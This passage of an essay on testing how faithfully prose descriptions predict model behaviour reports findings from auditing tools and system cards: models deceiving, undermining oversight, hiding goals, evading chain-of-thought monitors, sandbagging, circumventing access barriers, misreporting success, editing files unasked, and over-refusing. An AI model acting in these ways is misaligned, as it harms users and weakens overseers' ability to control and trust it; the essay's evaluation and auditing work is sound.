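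The tester should then ask someone who had no part in writing the revised description to look for cases it gets wrong. People who have settled on an explanation tend to choose tests that fit it, and language models have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that investigated other models often fixated on its early hypotheses. GPT-4 also missed small irregular regions in FIND's functions, even with a warning that they might exist. The second person needs only the description and access to the model, since the first tester's notes would probably pass on the same assumptions.

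After each revision, the tester needs new held-out inputs, because the revised description was written to fit the old counterexamples. The old ones are still worth rerunning in case a later change breaks something that worked. Some of the new inputs should be a random sample, to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, and others should come from a new deliberate search for counterexamples. The tester should report the two sets of results separately, because inputs chosen for their difficulty will produce many more errors than ordinary use.

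### Angluin's learner and teacher

The computer scientist Dana Angluin studied an idealised version of this cycle in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). A learner tries to identify a hidden rule that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. The learner can ask a teacher whether the rule accepts a particular string, or propose a complete hypothesis. The teacher confirms the hypothesis if it is right and returns a counterexample if it is wrong.

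For example, a door might have two buttons, A and B, and lock permanently if anyone presses A twice in a row. The learner tries pressing nothing, then A alone, then B alone. The door stays unlocked each time, so the learner proposes "It never locks". The teacher replies with the sequence A, A. The learner tries more sequences, such as A, B, A, and works out that the door has three states: locked, unlocked when the last press was A, and unlocked otherwise. The teacher accepts this hypothesis.

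Angluin's method works for any rule that a machine with a finite number of states can follow. If the smallest such machine has n states, the learner needs at most n − 1 counterexamples, because each one forces it to add at least one state. The total work grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample. When the method stops, its hypothesis matches the rule exactly.

The pharmacy can answer the learner's simpler kind of question by sending the assistant a message. But nobody can look at a description and say whether it is right about every possible message, so there is no perfect teacher. Without one, several of the guarantees lapse:

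- The final hypothesis may be wrong, because the learner has only failed to find a counterexample.
- The learner can't tell when to stop.
- Finding the next counterexample may take any amount of time.

The limit on the number of counterexamples still holds for the door, because every real counterexample forces the learner to add a state. It doesn't apply to prose descriptions of chat models, because such a description has no count of states that rises with each revision, and the model's responses are partly random.

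Angluin also showed that random tests can replace the teacher if the learner accepts being approximately right. Before settling on its ith hypothesis, the learner must find no disagreement on

nᵢ = (1 ÷ ε) × [ln(1 ÷ δ) + i × ln 2]

random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis it settles on is then wrong about no more than a share ε of inputs. If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, the first hypothesis needs 369 tests, the second 439 and the third 508. The number rises because each new hypothesis is another chance for a wrong one to pass by luck. A tester who has revised a description many times should therefore require a larger clean sample than the 300 tests that would do for a single description.

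This guarantee covers only the mix of inputs that the tests came from. It also allows a 1% error rate, so the questions about childproof caps could still go unnoticed.

### Petri and Bloom

Since 2025, several groups have built tools in which language models do the searching. Most of these tools look for harmful behaviour, but the same method can test a description of what a model ordinarily does. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that starts from a short human-written instruction, such as a situation to put the model in. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to use. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another line of questioning if one fails. A judge model scores the finished transcripts on 36 scales.

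Anthropic ran Petri with 111 instructions on 14 models and found examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Some models also tried to report their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. The researchers read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this, picked four features that might affect the behaviour, and then ran controlled tests of each feature on several models.

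Three of the features had large effects: how independently the model was acting, whether the company's leaders were involved, and whether any wrongdoing had occurred. The fourth, dramatic hints in the documents (such as a remark that a regulator must not find out), had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. A description based on Sonnet 3.7 would therefore have been wrong about most of the other models.

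The tests also produced a counterexample to the description "It reports serious wrongdoing". Models sometimes tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the water was safe according to the documents. A tester who used only scenarios involving real crimes would have missed this.

Petri's yield and false positive rate are hard to quantify. Anthropic warns that the judge may miss subtle cases and flag harmless ones, but doesn't say how often. In preliminary experiments, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.75 to 0.85. Petri also needs people to supply scenarios, because the models were poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. They were better at varying a scenario that a person had supplied, which suits the step of testing near a boundary.

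Bloom starts from a named behaviour and estimates how often it occurs. One model writes scenarios that might produce the behaviour, another acts them out with the tested model, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, such as becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The tool distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary models. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. This is good agreement, though a correlation doesn't show what share of the judge's positive verdicts were wrong.

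Bloom is less suitable for changing one feature at a time, because it writes new scenarios on each run and can't guarantee that two of them differ by a single word. For that, testers need its alternative mode, which sends fixed messages. Anthropic has since combined Bloom with the third version of Petri and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Agents with a known target

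Searchers are easier to evaluate when researchers have planted the behaviour, because they know what there is to find. Anthropic evaluated three agents this way.

| Agent's task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden goal that a model has learned to conceal | Found in 13% of single investigations, and 42% when another process combined many of them | Fixates on early hypotheses |
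| Build a test for a named behaviour | The test distinguished models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs | Fails on a few subtle or rare behaviours |
| Hold hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | A person must review many flagged transcripts |

Anthropic describes running many investigations at once, but the success rate rose only from 13% to 42%. Four independent investigations would be enough to reach 43% (1 − 0.87⁴) if a right answer were always recognised. So either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the process that combined their findings often failed to pick out the right one.

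The agent that looked for a hidden goal could also examine the model's internal activations and search its training data, and both were important to its success. An outside tester who can only query the model should expect to do worse. Anthropic had also used the same hidden-goal exercise while developing the agent, which may have made the result look better than it otherwise would. The agent that flagged concerning conversations left much of the work to human reviewers, and Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of its flags that were mistaken.

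### Transluce's investigators

Researchers from Stanford and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, trained an investigator model to search for prompts that produce a chosen response (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*). They first recorded a model's responses to many prompts, then trained the investigator to work backwards from a response to a prompt that might produce it. Further training rewarded prompts that made the chosen response more likely. This requires the probability that the tested model gives to each response, which is more than ordinary query access provides.

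Without a penalty for repetition, the investigator often settled on one approach, such as asking the model to repeat the desired text. That produces the text but reveals almost nothing about the model. Li and colleagues therefore trained the investigator in rounds and penalised prompts similar to those it had already found, so that it would find new ones. A human tester could apply the same rule by counting ten rewordings of one counterexample as a single finding.

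When the researchers looked for false statements, the investigator succeeded 85% of the time. This refutes a description such as "It never makes things up", but it doesn't mean that 85% of the tested model's ordinary answers are false. The investigator had learned which prompts would produce false statements, and most users aren't trying to produce them.

Very rare behaviours are harder to find this way because nearly every attempt fails, which gives the investigator almost no feedback. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, describes a remedy called the propensity bound, which samples responses from a separate model to give the investigator a smoother signal. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles Transluce, the investigator looks for realistic prompts and gets a lower bound on how often the studied model's responses meet a stated criterion.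 This complements the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on how often a description fails. However, the lower bound covers only the prompts the investigator chose, so the rate for customers' prompts could be lower.

### Disputed counterexamples

An automated judge may report a counterexample that a person would reject. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut short 100 real coding-assistant sessions and had a language model continue each one as the user. In one version of the test, this simulated user asked questions, such as why some code was slow, but never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6, though someone might expect a coding assistant only to answer such questions. When asked in one session whether something was feasible, DeepSeek built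 it.

A person then judged ten of the cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and disagreed with three of them. After adjusting for how they had chosen the ten, Lim and Neo estimated the judge's precision at 0.55 and its recall at 1.00. This means the person would have accepted only about 55% of the cases the judge flagged, but the judge missed none that the person counted. If the precision were the same for all three models, the counts would fall to about 17, 8 and 3, though ten checks are far too few to make these figures reliable.

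Lim and Neo attribute the three disagreements to the person's reading of the instructions. In each case, the model had changed only comments or documents, not the way the program worked. The judge had applied the instructions correctly, because they counted an edit to any file. Both readings are reasonable, but they test different descriptions. The three cases are counterexamples to "It doesn't edit files when asked a question", but not to "It doesn't change the program when asked a question".

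*Eval-Pair Matrix* contains a similar mismatch, because the judges looked for any error while the label recorded only whether an answer had repeated one planted false claim. As a result, 22 of the 25 apparent false alarms were real errors. The same dispute would arise over childproof caps in the pharmacy example. If "mentions a child" includes any use of the word, the description predicts a refusal to discuss the caps.

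### Existence and frequency

A counterexample proves that an exception exists, but not that it is common. An adult's question about a dose and a question about childproof caps are each a counterexample to a description of the pharmacy assistant. But adults' dose questions make up 4% of messages and questions about caps make up 0.01%, so a description that is wrong about the adults' questions will be wrong about 400 times as many messages as one that is wrong about caps.

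The remedy is to measure how often the exception occurs in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did this with 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of sessions (roughly 170), and severe cases of agents evading monitoring also in around 2%. The pharmacy could similarly search its records for messages about caps or adults' dose questions.

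Scores from automated searchers can't replace this count. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the tool to 181 instructions, warns that its scores depend on how many instructions could plausibly produce each behaviour, and that this mix is largely arbitrary. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Bloom's figures are closer to a frequency, but they come from scenarios that a language model wrote to bring out the behaviour.

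### Revising without endless exceptions

Adding a clause for every counterexample can make a description too long to use. After the first two messages, the analyst could have written, "It declines questions about medicine doses, unless an adult asks about their own dose, and it also declines questions about sun cream for children." This fits everything the analyst had seen by then, but it is wrong about toothbrushes for children and would soon need another clause.

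Counterexamples are more useful when the writer looks for one rule that explains several of them, instead of patching the description with an exception for each. For example, "It declines every message that mentions a child" is shorter than the patched description and covers more cases. Testing on new inputs helps to tell a general rule from a patch, because a patch usually fixes only the cases that prompted it.

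Sometimes there is no simpler rule, and the writer has to decide whether an exception is worth the reader's attention. A clause about childproof caps would raise fidelity by only 0.01 percentage points and might make managers more likely to forget the main rule, so it belongs in a separate list of known exceptions. An exception involving dangerous advice would belong in the main description, however rare.

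### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no counterexample may mean that the description is right, or that the searcher was bad at searching. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the searcher was to find an exception if there was one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If a search would find such a goal with probability d, and never reports one that doesn't exist, the chance that the model has a hidden goal after a failed search is

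(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

A single run of Anthropic's investigator has a detection rate of 13%, so if it finds nothing, the auditor's estimate that the model has a hidden goal falls only from 50% to 47%. The combined investigations have a detection rate of 42%, and finding nothing would lower the same 50% estimate to 37%. A search that found 95% of hidden goals would lower it to 5%. The 13% and 42% rates come from one planted goal, and real ones could be easier or harder to find.

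The result can depend on which model does the searching. In one of Bloom's tests, Gupta and colleagues had different models converse with the version of Claude that became more and more enthusiastic. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the searcher, that version scored about six points higher than the ordinary model on the 10-point scale. With GPT-5, the difference was about one point. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

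The tested model may also notice that it is in a test and behave differently. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47%. But several models also took less unrequested action in the new scenarios. The transcripts suggest that this wasn't always better behaviour, because the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunities to act among routine material and some models overlooked them. In some of Lim and Neo's runs, the tested model never reached the situation that the researchers wanted to study. Testers should therefore report how many of their attempts created the intended situation, along with the rest of their search effort.

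## Reporting fidelity in model cards, system cards and audits

Most people who deploy a model will never test a description of it. They rely on documents from the developer or an auditor, so a fidelity figure would be most useful in those documents. They already contain many claims about how a model tends to act, such as "It declines questions about medicine doses".

A model card is a developer's short record of what a model is for and how well it performs. Its intended readers include software developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the model, policymakers and people the model affects. A system card is a longer document that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a major release, and it usually also covers the safeguards around the model. In an audit, someone outside the team that built the model examines it, usually for a regulator, a customer or the developer's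 own management.

Model cards, system cards and audits overlap in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is more than 70 pages long, includes sections on tests by two outside evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Many people see only someone else's selection from such a document. For example, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews a later OpenAI card for newsletter readers and leaves out the parts that look exactly as expected.

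### What model cards measure

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that sets out a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses and measured performance. Developers would break the results down by groups of people and by conditions such as lighting, give confidence intervals where possible, and explain why they chose each measure and test set. Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing on difficult inputs as well as typical ones. For example, developers of a model for a workplace where the staff are all similar should also test it on people from outside that group, such as children and the elderly.

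"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card reports four error rates, each with a 95% confidence interval, broken down by gender and age. The model's "smiling" classifications were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

All these figures measure accuracy by comparing the model's outputs with the right answers, but they don't test the prose in the card. The other sample card covers the first and fifth versions of a model that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated groups more evenly. Someone who read only the prose could not have told them apart, because the same sentence describes what both were trained to do.

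Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubt that anyone can soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading claims, deliberate or not, and suggest combining them with outside audits, adversarial testing and user feedback. A developer could complete every part of the paper's template and still include a claim about the model's behaviour that nobody had tested.

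### Behavioural claims in 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 claims in its executive summary that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". The summary doesn't give a rate or the number of requests, so "rarely" could mean one in 50 or one in 5,000. The claim is based on Anthropic's standard evaluations of its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity, where Anthropic calls the model's performance "broadly comparable" to that of the baseline, Claude Opus 5. To interpret the claim, a reader would need the refusal rate for each model, the number of requests and the rule for deciding which refusals were excessive.

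The claim also describes the model alone, while customers use the model together with its safeguards. Anthropic says in the same summary that it has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, and is working to reduce false positives from its classifiers. The safeguards could therefore block a security engineer's harmless request even if the model would have answered it. Anyone who used "rarely over-refused" to predict the whole system's responses would probably be wrong more often about security questions than about others.

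OpenAI gives more figures for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It claims that Astra is much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take harmful, unauthorised actions when using email, web browsers and other office software. The test tasks contained ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely, though each task had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a policy on when the model must ask the user for approval. The table shows how often something went wrong.

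| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the approval policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the approval policy (the default for users) | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The figures support the claim, but the size of the improvement depends on whether the policy is used. Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times Astra's with it. Users get the version with the policy. The policy also barely changed how often Astra leaked data (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it). OpenAI's table of these results has no margins of error, and its discussion of them doesn't include the number of tasks.

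These rates of behaviour are easy to convert into fidelity if a sentence makes the same prediction for every input. With the approval policy in place, the sentence "It completes office tasks without harmful side effects" would correctly predict 97.0% of Astra's results. It would also correctly predict an average of 93.0% of the three older models' results, so its specificity is only about 4 points.

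OpenAI claims that Astra is better than Sol at respecting restrictions. In one test, the model met a barrier partway through a task, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, with both models at their maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI built the test after Astra had finished training, so the test can't have been part of that training.

The claim predicts which model will do better, but not any single response. If the two models' results were independent, Astra alone would respect the barrier in 52% of pairs of runs, Sol alone in 7%, and both or neither in the other 41%. The claim is well supported as a comparison, but a reader who remembered it as "Astra respects restrictions" would be wrong about nearly one run in five on this test.

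Some other results are zeros or ratios. In difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI planted targets that the model was not supposed to attack. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A reader would need the number of runs to put an upper bound on Astra's rate even in this test, and the discussion of the result doesn't include it. In the text, OpenAI says that Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. That ratio would fit rates of 40% and 10%, or 0.4% and 0.1%.

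#### Choice of inputs and judge

OpenAI built some of its tests from conversations that its existing models had handled imperfectly. It warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, but the selection can also distort comparisons between models. For example, two equally good models might each mishandle 10% of requests, with unrelated mistakes. On a test of requests that the older model mishandled, the newer one will fail about 10% of the time, while the older one will probably fail on most of them again, so the newer model will look far better than the older one.

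The way a judge detects bad behaviour can cause a similar problem. OpenAI simulated Astra's performance on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The judge based its flags on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text the model generates as it works. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that text. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the judge missing misbehaviour.

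The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on the share of cases that the judge detects:

Astra's flags ÷ Sol's flags = (Astra's misbehaviour ÷ Sol's misbehaviour) × (share detected for Astra ÷ share detected for Sol)

The left-hand side is 0.47. If the judge detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, real misbehaviour would have fallen by 37% instead of 53%. These detection rates are invented, and the effect may be much smaller. OpenAI's evidence that Astra is harder to monitor comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors.

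Shorter versions also tend to omit qualifications. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a web page that summarises the card, repeats the claims that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol and received about half as many serious flags. In the card, the same paragraph also refers readers to the tests' limitations, including the possibility that Astra recognised them as tests, but the web page omits that sentence.

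### Tests of models' explanations

Claims about a model's reasoning are harder to support than claims about its actions. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues quote this sentence as evidence of a gap in available methods. Earlier tests looked for cases where a misleading prompt changed a model's answer without the model mentioning it, or where the reasoning contained errors. These failures become rarer as models improve, so there is less for the tests to measure even if the explanations are no more faithful.

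Their own measure, normalised gain, still works when models make few mistakes, so a developer who wants a figure for a card now has at least one method. The result would support a claim that the explanations help with prediction, but not that they fully account for the model's reasoning.

OpenAI instead measured Astra's monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads the model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. The card has a long chapter on it, including an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes deliberately underperform without being caught. Publishing these results is a clear advance on having no evaluation, but monitorability is not the same as faithfulness. A chain of thought could reveal every attempt at sabotage and still be a poor guide to how the model decides which loan applicant to approve.

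### What the rules require

None of the main European, Californian or New York rules requires a fidelity figure for behavioural claims.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form includes a model's architecture, training data, energy use and intended uses. Under a separate chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to describe a model's capabilities and tendencies and report safety evaluation results, but not to report how well someone could predict the model's behaviour from the description. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closer, because it requires the instructions for high-risk systems to be correct and to state the system's accuracy, but a very accurate system can still have instructions that describe it badly.

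California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition wouldn't help with most of the errors discussed here. The pharmacy analyst sincerely believed the sentence about doses, and a chatbot's refusals are not a catastrophic risk.

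Audits, which Illinois's SB 315 deals with, could catch inaccurate descriptions of a model's behaviour if auditors had to test the developer's claims against the model. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its own safety procedures could approve an inaccurate model card.

### A reporting entry

A developer could publish a short entry for each behavioural claim. The table shows what an entry would contain, using the analyst's sentence as an example. Some details of the pharmacy's test are invented to complete the entry.

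| Field | What to state | Entry for the pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording and what it predicts for all other inputs | "It declines questions about medicine doses", and it answers everything else |
| Scope | The inputs for which the claim is meant to hold | Customers' messages on the pharmacy's website |
| Model version | The model, its settings and safeguards, and the test date | The assistant as customers used it in March, with all its filters on |
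| Sampling | How the tester chose the held-out inputs, and how many | 1,000 messages drawn at random from that month, none of which the analyst had seen |
| Simulator and grader | Who made the predictions, what they knew, and who classified the replies | A reader who knew only that the assistant belonged to a pharmacy, and a pharmacist who didn't see the predictions |
| Fidelity | The share of correct predictions with a 95% interval, and results for the rare behaviour | 90% (88% to 92%), with 40 of 100 refusals predicted and 40 false alarms |
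| Baselines | Scores without the description and from a constant guess | 94% without the description, and 90% for "It never declines" |
| Search effort | How hard the tester looked for counterexamples, and with what result | Four chosen messages, all of which contradicted the claim |
| Known exceptions | Where the claim fails, and how often | Answers dose questions that don't mention a child (40 messages), and declines messages that mention a child but not a dose (60 messages) |

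The interval comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.02

The baseline of 94% is above this range. Because the reader made both sets of predictions about the same 1,000 messages, the two sets can also be compared more directly. The loss is 4 points, with an interval of about 3 to 5, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The interval accounts for chance in which messages the tester drew, but not for the choice of reader. The experiment by Mayne and colleagues showed that changing the simulator can move a score by several points. The pharmacy would therefore learn more from a second reader than from another 1,000 messages.

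The version field is easy to overlook. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Claude Opus 4.8's, and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the two are the same underlying model. The inference is reasonable, but an entry for Fable 5 should state that the tests were on Mythos 5. The date matters because results can change after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release, after finding a mistake in its test setup.

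A tester could measure known exceptions with a calculation that Mayne and colleagues used to find where explanations mislead. They divided the rate of badly misleading explanations when a feature changed by the rate when it didn't. When models predicted people's incomes, the ratio was about 1.4 for education, 1.25 for occupation and 1.0 for sex, race and age. Explanations were about 40% more likely to be badly misleading when two people differed in education than when they didn't. In the pharmacy example, the ratio would be about 13 for messages that mention a child, so a reader would know to check the replies to those messages.

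### Making the entry mandatory

Under a mandate, developers would have to publish such an entry for every behavioural claim in a card. One reason for a mandate is that it would make models easier to compare. At present, a customer choosing between two developers' models has to compare phrases such as "rarely over-refused" with percentages from unrelated tests. Even scores from one developer may not be comparable. OpenAI warns against comparing most scores in its older cards with those in the Astra card, because its policies, graders and test data have changed. Outsiders are trying to make comparison easier. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for example, turns developers' disclosures into trading cards so that people can compare models and find gaps in the reporting, although such a project can only compare what developers publish.

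A mandate would also change what people write. The analyst would have to print something like this:

> It declines questions about medicine doses. (This is right about 90% of customers' messages. Readers are right about 94% without it.)

Hardly anyone would publish that. The analyst would look at the exceptions, notice that the presence of a child explains all of them, and rewrite the sentence. Most of this benefit comes from the writer having to fill in the entry, so it doesn't depend on customers reading it.

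Such a rule couldn't cover some statements. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Readers can't tell from these labels how much the estimate rose. A number would help, but it would be a forecast of a rare event, and nobody could check it on 1,000 held-out inputs.

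#### Cost

Suppose a card contains 20 testable claims. If three simulators each predict 1,000 responses per claim, both with and without the description, they make 120,000 predictions in total. People would also have to check a sample of the grading. Developers would need to repeat much of this for each release, and releases are frequent. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out less than eleven weeks after the card for Astra.

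The largest developers can probably afford these tests. They can use language models to make most of the predictions, and they can test all claims about the same kind of input on one set of responses from the model being described. OpenAI's simulation of Codex was already a test of this size. Cost is a more serious objection for a small company that sells chatbots to pharmacies. It could use a smaller sample, since about 140 inputs are enough for a margin of 5 points when fidelity is near 90%. It could also test only the claims that a customer's safety depends on.

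#### Favourable test sets

A developer who chooses the test inputs can choose easy ones, such as the questions about children's doses on which the analyst's sentence scores 100%. The scope field offers some protection because the entry would have to name that narrow range, but a less careful manager would miss it and see only the score.

Having someone other than the developer choose the inputs would be safer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend including publicly available test sets, which let outsiders repeat the measurements. But developers can train on public test sets, and models can learn to recognise them. An auditor could instead draw a sample the developer hasn't seen. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about 3 to 5 percentage points, enough to detect that a claimed fidelity of 90% was really 80%. The auditor would still need realistic inputs, usually customers' messages,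 and privacy law may restrict access to them.

#### Retreat into vagueness

If only testable claims need an entry, writers have a reason to make their claims untestable. The analyst could replace the sentence with "The assistant takes a careful approach to health topics", which predicts no specific behaviour. Developers' lawyers might well prefer this wording. Readers would be worse off, because a manager can at least check a sentence about doses, even if it is inaccurate.

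If developers had to report a coverage figure, which would be 0% for this sentence, those who often wrote such sentences would be embarrassed, but customers still wouldn't get the information they need. A regulator could go further and list questions that every card must answer for a given use. For a pharmacy assistant, one question would be whether it gives adults advice about doses. A developer can't avoid that question with vague wording, but the list will omit any question its writers didn't think of.

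#### Numbers that persuade

A fidelity figure could make a bad description more convincing. "90% accurate" sounds like the result of careful work, and many readers won't ask what the score would have been without the description. Precise figures can mislead even when they are correct. OpenAI reports in Astra's card that the model resisted 99.79% of attempts in an internal test of indirect prompt injection, where malicious instructions are hidden in material the model reads. The card also includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside company, with 1,810 selected attacks. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, their estimated success rate was 8.5%.

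The two results are compatible because the tests used different attacks and counted success differently. If each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, about 3% of attackers will succeed at least once in 15 tries. Gray Swan's attacks may also have been harder to resist. Even so, a customer who saw only "99.79%" would probably feel much safer than one who saw only "8.5%".

Removing the numbers wouldn't solve this, since "significantly more robust" can create the same false confidence and is harder to check. Requiring the baseline to appear in the same sentence as the fidelity figure, in the same type size, would help. Researchers could test whether that is enough by showing one group of managers the analyst's sentence alone, a second group the sentence with "90%", and a third the sentence with both "90%" and "94%", then asking each group whether they would rely on it. If the 90%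 alone made people more likely to rely on the sentence, a rule that allowed it to appear alone would do harm.

#### A narrower rule

These objections are weaker if the rule covers only the behavioural claims people use to decide where human checks are needed. "It declines questions about medicine doses" is such a claim, because managers who believe it won't have a pharmacist review the assistant's advice. Developers would publish a full entry for each of these claims, and an auditor would choose at least some of the inputs. Other claims, such as "It has a friendly tone", could appear without an entry, as long as the card marked them "not tested".

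Under the narrower rule, people could still disagree about which claims matter, and developers would sometimes put a claim in the wrong group. But the label takes almost no work to add, so even the smallest company could use it. If the analyst's sentence had included the label, a manager would have had a reason to ask the assistant how much ibuprofen an adult can take.
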